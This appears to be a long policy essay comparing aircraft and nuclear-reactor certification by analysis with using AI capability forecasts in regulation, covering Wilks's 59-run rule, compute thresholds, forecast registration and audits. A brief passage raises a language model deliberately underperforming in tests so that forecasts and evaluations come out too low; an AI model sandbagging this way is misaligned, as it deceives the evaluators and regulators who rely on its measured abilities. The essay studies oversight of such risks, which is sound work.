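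In February 2006, Airbus tested the wing of its new A380 airliner by bending it until it broke. The *limit load* is the greatest load an aircraft is expected to meet in service. A wing must also withstand its *ultimate load*, which is 1.5 times the limit load. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that the wing had already passed the test at limit load.

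The A380 wing broke in testing before it reached ultimate load. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* reports that it failed at 145 percent of limit load, after bending more than 24 feet. At that load, the wing was 3.3 percent short of the required 150 percent. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* quotes Airbus's head of engineering, who gave a range of 1.45 to 1.5 times limit load. ATW's *Other News* (2006) reports the same range and places the rupture between the wing's two engines.

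Airbus strengthened the area that had failed, which added about 30 kilograms. It then used the test measurements to calculate the strength of the modified wing instead of breaking a second full-size wing. The regulators accepted this analysis, with the test as supporting evidence, as proof that the wing could bear 1.5 times the limit load. EASA and the FAA certified the aircraft in December 2006.

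This was a reasonable decision, because Airbus had just broken the wing in a test, knew where it was weak, made only a local repair there, and had to extrapolate by at most a few percent in load. The FAA's warning about calibration still applies, though, because Airbus corrected its calculation with the same test that had shown the original design was too weak.

The prediction for the A380 wing was off by about 3 percent, well within the 10 percent the FAA accepts for seats. The wing failed the test because the designers had left almost no spare strength, since every extra kilogram in a wing increases fuel use for the life of the aircraft. Boeing's 777 wing had broken at 154 percent in 1995. An error of the same size there would have gone unnoticed if the wing was stronger than predicted, but would have put it at risk of failing if it was weaker.

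The requirement to test to ultimate load has since become more flexible. Under the FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards*, the strength rule now specifies the load levels that tests must reach. When the FAA proposed the change, it referred to a "sufficient" level of testing, which in some cases could be below ultimate load. A test of the A380's wing that stopped at 140 percent would not have revealed the problem.

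Regulators also keep checking aircraft after certification. EASA (2012) ordered inspections for cracks in part of the A380's front wing spar, with the first due before an aircraft had made 3,074 flights and repeats at least every 1,250 flights.

### Where aircraft calculations fall short

Calculations are much less reliable when air stops flowing smoothly over a wing, as it does when an aircraft is close to stalling. Juan Alonso, a Stanford professor who contributed to NASA's guide to certification by analysis, told Button that the method most manufacturers use can differ by 10 to 15 percent from a more accurate one when predicting maximum lift. The minimum flying speed varies with the inverse square root of maximum lift, so the error in speed would be roughly 5 to 8 percent, which matters a great deal to a pilot taking off from a short runway.

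In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a certification flight in New Mexico, killing all four people aboard. The company was trying to show that the aircraft could take off at a low speed on one engine, and a wing stalled just after it left the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Gulfstream had not checked its target speeds with a simulation, which could have shown that they were not achievable. The crash supports using predictions more, because testing can be dangerous. However, a simulation accurate enough to justify calling off a dangerous flight may not be accurate enough to replace a safe one.

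EASA decides case by case whether to accept a virtual test. Willem Doeland, a specialist at the agency, told Button that it considers how much the structure, materials and systems have changed, and how much experience it has with the applicant and the software. The further a design departs from familiar ones, the more testing the agency requires. Doeland acknowledged that EASA sometimes lacks the knowledge to judge the software and the resources to acquire that knowledge. It therefore encourages software developers to set their own quality standards, so its check on the calculation depends partly on those developers.

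*The limits of certification by analysis*, a letter to the trade magazine Aerospace America, makes the stronger criticism that results from simulations of several interacting physical processes are closer to expert opinion than to physics, because each simulation contains assumptions, approximations and numerical errors. That seems too harsh for simulations of an antenna on a familiar fuselage, but fair for simulations of a wing near its stall.

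In 2021, NASA published a plan for wider use, *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery, 2021). It sets out a 20-year vision for virtual flight and engine tests, and its technology plan includes a separate strand on measuring uncertainty. The industry body for aerospace engineers issued its own recommended practice that year, *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification*. The central problem is still unsolved. Bekemeyer and colleagues write that manufacturers and regulators have yet to agree how confident they must be in a prediction before it can replace a test. In *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) expect wider use to become possible only between 2040 and 2050. In June 2026, Aviation Week still described certification by analysis as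 an idea that had yet to materialise (*DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner*).

The worst recent failure of aircraft certification came from a wrong prediction about how pilots would behave. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would recognise and correct a faulty activation of an automatic system within seconds. In 2018 and 2019, two crews could not, and 346 people died. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, under a delegation program that the agency supervised. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, Congress then passed a law requiring extensive changes to the program and its oversight, and a review of the guidance on how flight-deck design accounts for human behaviour.

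### Permission to build a reactor, then to run it

Nuclear regulators depend on calculation much more than aviation regulators do because, as Bekemeyer and colleagues point out, testing a reactor is risky and expensive. For example, no one deliberately breaks the main cooling pipe of a working power station to test whether the fuel melts.

Under the traditional American procedure, the applicant first submits a *preliminary safety analysis report* to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which may grant a *construction permit*. The applicant later submits a *final safety analysis report*, which describes the finished design, and the NRC decides whether to grant an *operating license*.

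Under 10 CFR 50.35, the applicant must describe the main features of the design and the principles behind them at the first step, but can leave other technical details for the final report if they can reasonably wait. If a safety feature still needs research, the applicant must describe a program to settle the question. The NRC must then find reasonable assurance that the research will succeed by the planned end of construction, and that the plant can operate at the chosen site without undue risk to the public.

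The permit therefore rests partly on a prediction about research that nobody has done. But issuing it doesn't mean the NRC has approved the safety of any part of the design, unless the applicant asked for approval of a particular feature and got it. The applicant builds at its own financial risk.

In December 2023, the NRC gave Kairos Power a permit to build Hermes, a 35-megawatt test reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Molten salt will cool the reactor instead of water. The NRC had not permitted a reactor without water cooling for more than 50 years, so there was little recent operating experience to draw on. Kairos still had to research how its fuel pebbles would behave, how well its steel would hold up at high temperatures, and whether its computer codes were accurate.

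For the permit, Kairos assumed a release of radioactive material worse than any it expected from a real accident, and calculated that people near the site would still receive doses below the legal limit. Kairos could use this pessimistic bound at that stage, instead of predicting exactly how an accident would unfold, because the reactor is small and the NRC would review the final design before anyone ran it.

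The main weakness of the two-step procedure is that the second decision comes after the owner has spent most of the money. In an extreme case, the NRC halted safety-related construction at the almost finished Zimmer plant in Ohio in 1982 because of widespread failures in quality control. The owners abandoned the nuclear project in 1984, when the plant was about 97 percent complete, and converted it to burn coal. The later check worked, but it was extremely expensive. When refusing a license would cause such a loss, the regulator is also under pressure to approve the plant.

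### One license, with tests before fuel

Since 1989, an applicant has been able to request a *combined license*, which covers construction and operation. The NRC reviews an essentially complete design before construction starts. The license lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with acceptance criteria, and the owner can't load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has met all the criteria.

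Vogtle unit 3 in Georgia was the first American reactor to go through the whole process. The NRC issued the license in February 2012 and made its finding in August 2022, after the owner had completed almost 400 items on the list. The reactor entered commercial service in July 2023.

Inspections during those ten years found problems that no analysis of the design could have shown. In 2021, NRC inspectors found that workers had departed from a sound design by not keeping safety-related electrical cables properly separated. A single fire or fault could have disabled both a piece of equipment and its backup.

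However, meeting the pass marks mainly shows that the owner has built the plant as licensed, and many of the accident predictions remain untested. After loading fuel, the operators raise the power in stages and compare the reactor's behaviour with the predictions at each stage, but they don't test how it would behave in a major accident. A combined license also makes changes harder, because the owner may need the NRC's approval to change a detail that proves impractical during construction.

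### Predicting the effects of a broken pipe

The most important accident prediction for a water-cooled reactor is what happens when a large cooling-water pipe breaks. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power. Emergency pumps have to get water back to the fuel before it overheats.

In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling with Semiscale, a small electrically heated model of a reactor. Most of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the simulated core. The government's engineers argued that the model was too small and too unlike a real reactor for the result to apply. They may well have been right, but they had no large test to prove it, and long public hearings revealed that the government's own experts disagreed about the computer codes.

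The rule that followed, 10 CFR 50.46, limits the calculated temperature of the *cladding*, the metal tube around the fuel, to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Near and above that temperature, the cladding reacts quickly with steam, which releases more heat and makes the cladding brittle. The rule also limits how much of the cladding may oxidise and how much hydrogen the reaction may produce, and requires the core to stay in a shape that water can cool.

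The original rule dealt with uncertainty by requiring pessimistic assumptions. For example, engineers had to assume 20 percent more decay heat than the accepted standard predicted. They did not have to estimate the probability of an error, because the assumptions were meant to outweigh it.

Better evidence came later, some of it from the Loss-of-Fluid Test in Idaho, a 50-megawatt nuclear reactor that researchers built to study accidents. In its first test with nuclear heat, in 1978, the fuel cooled sooner than the codes had predicted. The codes were wrong about an important part of the process, but the error was on the safe side.

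In 1988, after more than a decade of such research, the NRC added a second option. Owners can use a *best-estimate* model, which aims to predict what would really happen, if they also calculate the uncertainty and show a high probability that the plant will stay within the limits. The NRC has accepted 95 percent as high enough. Owners often use the 95/95 rule mentioned earlier, applied to the share of possible results that fall below the reported temperature.

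Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pessimistic method gives a peak temperature of 2,150°F, while the best-estimate method gives a typical value of 1,600°F and a 95/95 bound of 1,950°F. The calculated margin below the 2,200°F limit grows from 50 to 250 degrees, although the plant is no safer. The owner could use part of that margin to run the reactor at higher power. Critics can fairly object that the old method's hidden margin also covered errors nobody knew about, while the new bound covers only those included in the calculation.

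### Where the 59 runs come from

To find a 95/95 bound, engineers list the uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat, the size of the break and how fast heat passes from the fuel to the water. They give each input a range of plausible values, draw a random value from each range, and run the computer model. They repeat this many times and report the highest temperature.

The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in 1941 how many repetitions are necessary. Let T be the temperature that 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below. The engineers don't know T, but each random run has a 0.95 probability of falling below it. The probability that all n runs fall below it is 0.95ⁿ, so the probability that at least one reaches T or goes higher is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. They need

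1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

With 58 runs, the confidence is 94.9 percent, which is just too low, and with 59 it is 95.2 percent. The result does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs or the shape of the temperature distribution, so engineers find the formula especially useful for slow, complicated models.

The highest of 59 results is usually well above T. On average, it exceeds 98.3 percent of possible results. An owner that wants a less pessimistic bound can do more runs and report the second or third highest result instead.

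| Runs | Result reported | Confidence that it is at least T | Average share of possible runs below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| 93 | Second highest | 95.0% | 97.9% |
| 124 | Third highest | 95.0% | 97.6% |

In 2004, the NRC approved a method from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse that also uses 124 runs, but does so to cover three limits at once: the peak temperature and two measures of oxidation. The highest value of each across the runs forms a joint 95/95 bound.

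The formula works only if the engineers fix the procedure beforehand. If they ran two sets of 59 and reported the set with the lower peak, both peaks would have to reach T for the bound to hold. The confidence would fall to 0.952², or about 91 percent, and with three sets it would fall to 86 percent. So an inspector needs to know about the runs an owner discarded as well as those it submitted.

Alonso told Button that passengers should want a probability of at least 99.9999 percent that an aircraft will meet a safety threshold. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 million runs under Wilks's formula. Alonso expects 100,000 simulations to become fairly normal, but not for another 10 to 15 years.

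More importantly, all 59 runs use the same computer program, so they share its mistakes. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages in a reactor, so it runs hotter and stores more heat. Some approved programs did not fully account for this, and the NRC warned reactor owners in 2009 and 2011 that their calculated temperatures could be too low. Measurements on real fuel revealed the error, which even 5,900 runs of the program would not have done.

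The license depends on a prediction that the owner must keep up to date for as long as the reactor runs. The rule requires owners to report changes and errors in their models to the NRC at least once a year. If the effects on the predicted peak temperature add up to more than 50°F, the owner has 30 days to report them and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

### Accidents outside the calculation

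The broken-pipe rule did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Regulators had concentrated on large breaks, but this accident began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut back the flow. Even codes that simulated a large pipe break perfectly could have failed to predict this accident.

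The safety prediction for Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant failed in 2011 because its inputs were wrong. The plant's owner had assessed it for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the waves reached around 14. A 2008 calculation had suggested that waves of more than 15 metres were possible, but the owner treated the result as tentative and did not raise the plant's defences in time. A commission of Japan's parliament later blamed the close relationship between the owner and its regulators.

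American law gives the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, a role in licensing power reactors. The committee reviews applications to build and run them and reports publicly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff also run some accident calculations with their own computer codes. An applicant that picked favourable assumptions would have to convince independent reviewers with no money in the project.

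These procedures are changing. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to issue final revised regulations within 18 months and to take no more than 18 months to decide on each application for a new reactor. He also told it to reduce the advisory committee's role to the minimum the law requires. Supporters think slow reviews have kept safer designs off the market, while critics fear that fixed deadlines and less outside scrutiny will make it easier for weak analyses to pass. Congress had already told the NRC in 2019 to write rules suited to new types of reactor. The resulting framework, Part 53, keeps both the two-step and the combined route, but relies more on an analysis of each design's risks than on limits written for water-cooled fuel.

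The conditions in aviation and nuclear regulation that matter for AI are known physics, tests at smaller scale, operating experience with similar designs, a later check before the greatest danger arises, and review by people independent of the applicant.

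## How much regulatory weight can a capability forecast bear?

Aviation and nuclear regulators hold predictions to a higher standard when more depends on them. The same approach suits AI, because a forecast that is off by six months may be accurate enough for booking testers but far too inaccurate to justify skipping the tests.

### What an error would cost

A regulator can compare the cost of a precaution, C, with the harm it would prevent, H. If p is the probability that the planned model will be dangerous, the precaution is worth taking when

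p > C/H

Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous model would cause $2 billion of harm if nobody took precautions. Delaying the run to improve security costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5 percent. A full evaluation costs $2 million, so it is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.1 percent. In the earlier example with six small models, the planned run had about a 6 percent chance of scoring above 60 percent. If a model scoring above 60 percent is dangerous, even this very uncertain forecast justifies both the delay and the evaluation.

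The developer would have to show that p is below 0.1 percent to justify skipping the evaluation. That would take 2,995 comparable forecasts without a miss, by the same formula that gave the 59 reactor calculations. A mediocre forecast can therefore justify adding a duty even when it is too weak to justify removing one.

The answer also depends on how bad the harm could be. If the run is worth $1 billion to society and the possible harm is $2 billion, forbidding the run makes sense only when p is above 50 percent. If the possible harm were $200 billion, the threshold would be 0.5 percent. Two people who accept the same forecast can therefore disagree about whether to stop the run because they estimate the harm differently.

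| Use of the forecast | Result of an error | Accuracy needed | Does the published evidence reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling tests | Tests come too early or too late | Within the gap between two rounds of tests | Mostly, with a calendar limit as a backstop |
| Giving early notice | A needless form, or a regulator who learns of a model late | Compute to within about 30 percent, or a rough place among current models | Yes for compute, partly for ability |
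| Preparing safeguards | Wasted money, or weak security around dangerous weights | An upper bound that seldom fails, some months ahead | Enough to justify adding safeguards, not to show that they suffice |
| Exempting a model from evaluation | Nobody looks for the danger | An upper bound on dangerous abilities that almost never fails | No, for models near the frontier |
| Permitting or forbidding a run | A dangerous model exists, or a useful one never does | Reliable bounds in both directions | No |

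Forecast errors matter least when the forecast is used to schedule tests, because the next test corrects them. Claude Mythos Preview arrived about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend, which would have disrupted a six-month schedule without making it useless.

Anthropic's six-week delay of its next pretraining run is a recent example of preparing safeguards early. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. He gives no forecast score there, and Anthropic may not have needed one to decide. The harm from a false alarm also seems tolerable, and it would probably fall more on the company than on the public. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

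An exemption from testing is riskier because it removes the test that would have exposed an error in the forecast. Developers well behind the frontier have a better case for an exemption, but even for them a few days of automated benchmarks would be an easy check.

Testing usually reveals that a training run should have been blocked, though only after the weights exist, whereas a mistaken ban may never be discovered because nobody trains the model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would let the government block a training run if it posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls, given the state of risk assessment. Judging by the forecasting record, that doubt is justified. The case for the power is that companies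 would otherwise make the same uncertain calls about their own products.

### The conditions from aviation and nuclear power

Before a seat manufacturer can use a computer model as evidence, it agrees with the FAA on the range of seats and crashes the model covers. Pretraining loss comes closest to having such a *validated domain*. In the best published cases, a developer that keeps its training recipe fixed can predict loss at a few hundred times the compute with a small error. But developers keep changing the recipe. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss began falling seven times faster in 2026, so a domain validated in 2025 might already be out of date.

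Test scores have no comparable domain, and even the current pace of improvement is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. A six-month forecast would have to allow for about 7 to 17 months of progress at the old pace.

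*Quantified error* is even rarer. The FAA could set its margin for seats because laboratories had repeated the same test and knew how much the results varied, but the best-known forecasts for large AI models had no uncertainty interval.

AI developers do better on *scaled tests*. Training a series of small models takes little compute compared with the main run, and each one is a real model, whereas Semiscale used electric heaters to imitate a reactor core. But an ability can be absent from all the small models, which leaves almost nothing to extrapolate from.

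AI also has a *later check*, but it comes once the model is finished and already worth stealing. The NRC, by contrast, can inspect a finished nuclear plant before the main danger begins, because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down. Tests on intermediate models are closer to an inspection before fuel loading, if the developer secures those models too.

The check can also be inconclusive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody can fully score a forecast of when a model would cross a threshold if experts with private data cannot settle whether an existing model has crossed it.

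METR's work is a real example of *independent review*. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. However, the NRC's advisory committee reports publicly, while Anthropic had the right to redact METR's reviews. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. These reviews also judged existing models, which is easier than judging a forecast.

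### Where the comparison fails

Reactor engineers know which outcomes they need to predict, such as whether the fuel cladding will stay below a certain temperature. Three Mile Island showed that they can overlook a route to an accident, but they already knew that overheated fuel was a danger. Nobody has a complete list of the dangerous abilities an AI model could gain. A forecast of ten benchmark scores could be exactly right and still miss a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to measure.

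A developer also cannot repeat a frontier run 59 times. Reactor engineers can repeat simulations of accidents because the physics is mostly known, but the only cheap simulation of a training run is a smaller training run. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, 59 full runs would cost about $4.1 billion in rented chips. At 10²² FLOP, 59 runs would cost around $400,000, which is affordable. They would measure the noise at that size very well, but would not show whether the curve holds over the next four powers of ten.

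Unlike a wing, a language model may also deliberately underperform in a test, which would make a forecast fitted to its scores too low. Aviation's rules about margins don't cover that, and more test runs would not help if every model underperformed.

### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler support using training compute in regulation even though they call it a very crude proxy for risk. They argue that a regulator should attach light, provisional duties to crude measures and save burdensome, definitive ones for better measures. Compute is known before training, outsiders can verify it, and a developer can't easily reduce it without weakening the model. They would therefore use compute to decide who has to notify the regulator and undergo closer scrutiny, and capability tests to decide most of what happens next. They would also allow some precautions based on compute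 alone, if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

Other regulators also use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler point to American environmental assessments, which begin by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and to the EU's extra duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. A platform's size is a reasonable first check for potential harm, although it doesn't prove that the platform does harm.

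Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for fixed thresholds to work. Smaller models regularly overtake larger ones from a year or two before. Heim and Koessler replied that this argument misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which act as a filter and can be useful even if they wrongly let some models through. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, leaving time to adjust.

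Later developments have given more support to Hooker's last point. Reasoning models improved abruptly with little extra compute. A 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compares GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on hard maths problems. The improvement probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute now looks mistaken, though it was reasonable when fine-tuning used about 1 percent of the total.

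Epoch AI and its co-authors see three problems for compute-based policy. One is that different kinds of compute have unequal value. Another is that the usual total leaves out some of the compute developers use. A small model can learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher", which is called *distillation*. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Developers also train separate *reward models* to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and the quality of that grading affects what the main model learns. The third problem is that tools and supporting software add abilities after training, when there is no more training compute to count.

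The essay still treats compute as valuable, for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler, and does not conclude that governments should abandon it. It suggests research into better measures, a broader set of evaluations, and rules that apply to particular uses of AI or to whole companies. A rule for whole companies would reduce the need to forecast anything about a single run, but it would also cover many harmless models.

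In December 2026, McCandlish's disclosure about Claude intensified the dispute. According to IT之家, he thinks that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He also wants regulation to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, although it expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

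Lowering the threshold tenfold would help, but perhaps not for long. If better methods triple effective compute each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, they would offset the reduction in about two years. Epoch AI and its co-authors object more strongly. They think periodic updates would be enough if pretraining were the only part of training becoming more efficient, but they doubt that updating the threshold is enough when the whole training process is changing.

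The disclosure may matter even more for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters could soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already. In the same thread, Nesov offers a partial answer based on guesses about Anthropic's models. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. Both could be right, depending on how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

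### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would put more of the burden on developers. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, they list seven assumptions behind the usual way of forecasting danger, which is to look for warning signs in today's models:

- The developer has thought of every relevant way the next model could cause harm.
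- The test tasks are good measures of the *precursor* abilities, the ones meant to give warning.
- A model cannot become dangerous without first gaining those precursors.
- The testers bring out the precursors if they are there.
- The gap in compute between precursor and danger is wide enough for a test to fall inside it.
- The developer is tracking everything that could raise capability, including data and algorithms as well as compute.
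- The forecasts themselves are accurate enough.

Developers would have to publish these assumptions, except where publication would be dangerous, and justify them to outside experts. If the experts found the justification inadequate, development would have to stop.

Anthropic's first policy tested the fifth assumption in practice. The policy relied on a sixfold gap that the company later found it could not establish. If the company had been required to defend the number beforehand, the weakness might have become apparent sooner.

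Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some items on the list. Tracking the inputs is feasible if companies report honestly, and experts might anticipate what human criminals would try. But they say nobody can currently justify the assumption that precursors always come first, or rule out unforeseen dangers from a model acting on its own. Their rule would therefore probably require much frontier development to stop now, and they may think that is the correct result. A government that doesn't want a halt could still require the declarations and respond to a weak one with more frequent tests or stronger security, which fits the comparison above better than an all-or-nothing penalty.

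According to Lifland, who supports the idea, Amodei's proposals include a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model. An assessment made at that point has to rest largely on a forecast of the model's capabilities, so adopting the proposals would make it more urgent to define in law what a good forecast contains.

### A forecaster with a stake in the answer

The developer has the small models, the training records and the staff who understand them. It also chooses which curve to fit, which benchmarks to use and how much effort to put into testing. A low forecast can spare it tests, security spending and delay. The developer can get one without falsifying anything, by picking the most reassuring of the curves that fit its small models.

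How a company describes a number near a threshold also matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it said was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

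The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, and the company gave METR the fuller version, so this is poor evidence of bad faith. It does show how a yes-or-no threshold encourages simplified public statements. Only one of 1.97 and 2.03 crosses the threshold, even though the difference between them is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

Companies can also gain from high forecasts, which impress investors and recruits. A company might therefore give a regulator a cautious forecast and investors an ambitious one, so the regulator should ask for both.

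### Registering, recording and auditing

Registering a forecast before training would stop a developer from choosing it after seeing the result. OpenAI did this internally for GPT-4's coding scores, so outsiders had to trust its word on the timing. A developer could prove the timing without revealing its plans by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of the forecast document, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if anyone alters a word. When training ends, the developer would give the document to the regulator, who would recalculate the code and check that it matches the published one.

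The document should contain the planned compute, the tests and tools, the central forecast, an upper bound, and every small training run, including those the developer left out of the fit. The regulator would also need to know how many forecasts the developer had registered, because otherwise the developer could file ten and later reveal only the most accurate one.

A published record of errors would follow. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that forecasters had no such track record, and warned that models might become dangerous before there had been enough generations to build one. Developers could build the record faster by pooling their results. If five developers each registered three runs a year, the record would reach 59 runs in about four years. But it would describe the industry's average reliability rather than any one company's, and a new technique such as reasoning could make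 everyone's forecasts wrong in the same year.

Outside audits are further along. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures such as the share of AI research that AI performs and how the company divides its compute. Larsen and colleagues describe a more technical audit for limits on pretraining loss. Auditors would read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. The same auditors could redo a capability forecast by fitting a different curve to the original small models' results, which would take days rather than months.

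Stricter duties after a missed forecast would give developers a reason to forecast carefully. Reactor owners and EU providers already face extra duties when figures they submitted prove substantially wrong. The size of the penalty would affect how cautious a bound a developer states. Suppose each extra point on a stated upper bound costs the developer one unit in additional safeguards, and each point by which the model later exceeds the bound costs k units. Raising the bound by a point then saves, on average, k times the probability that the model will exceed it, so the total expected cost is lowest when that probability is 1/k. With k = 20, the developer does best by stating the bound it believes the model has a 95 percent chance of staying within, but with k = 5 that chance falls to 80 percent.

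An outside tester would have to measure the final score, because a developer that had forecast too low could otherwise avoid the penalty by testing its own model badly.
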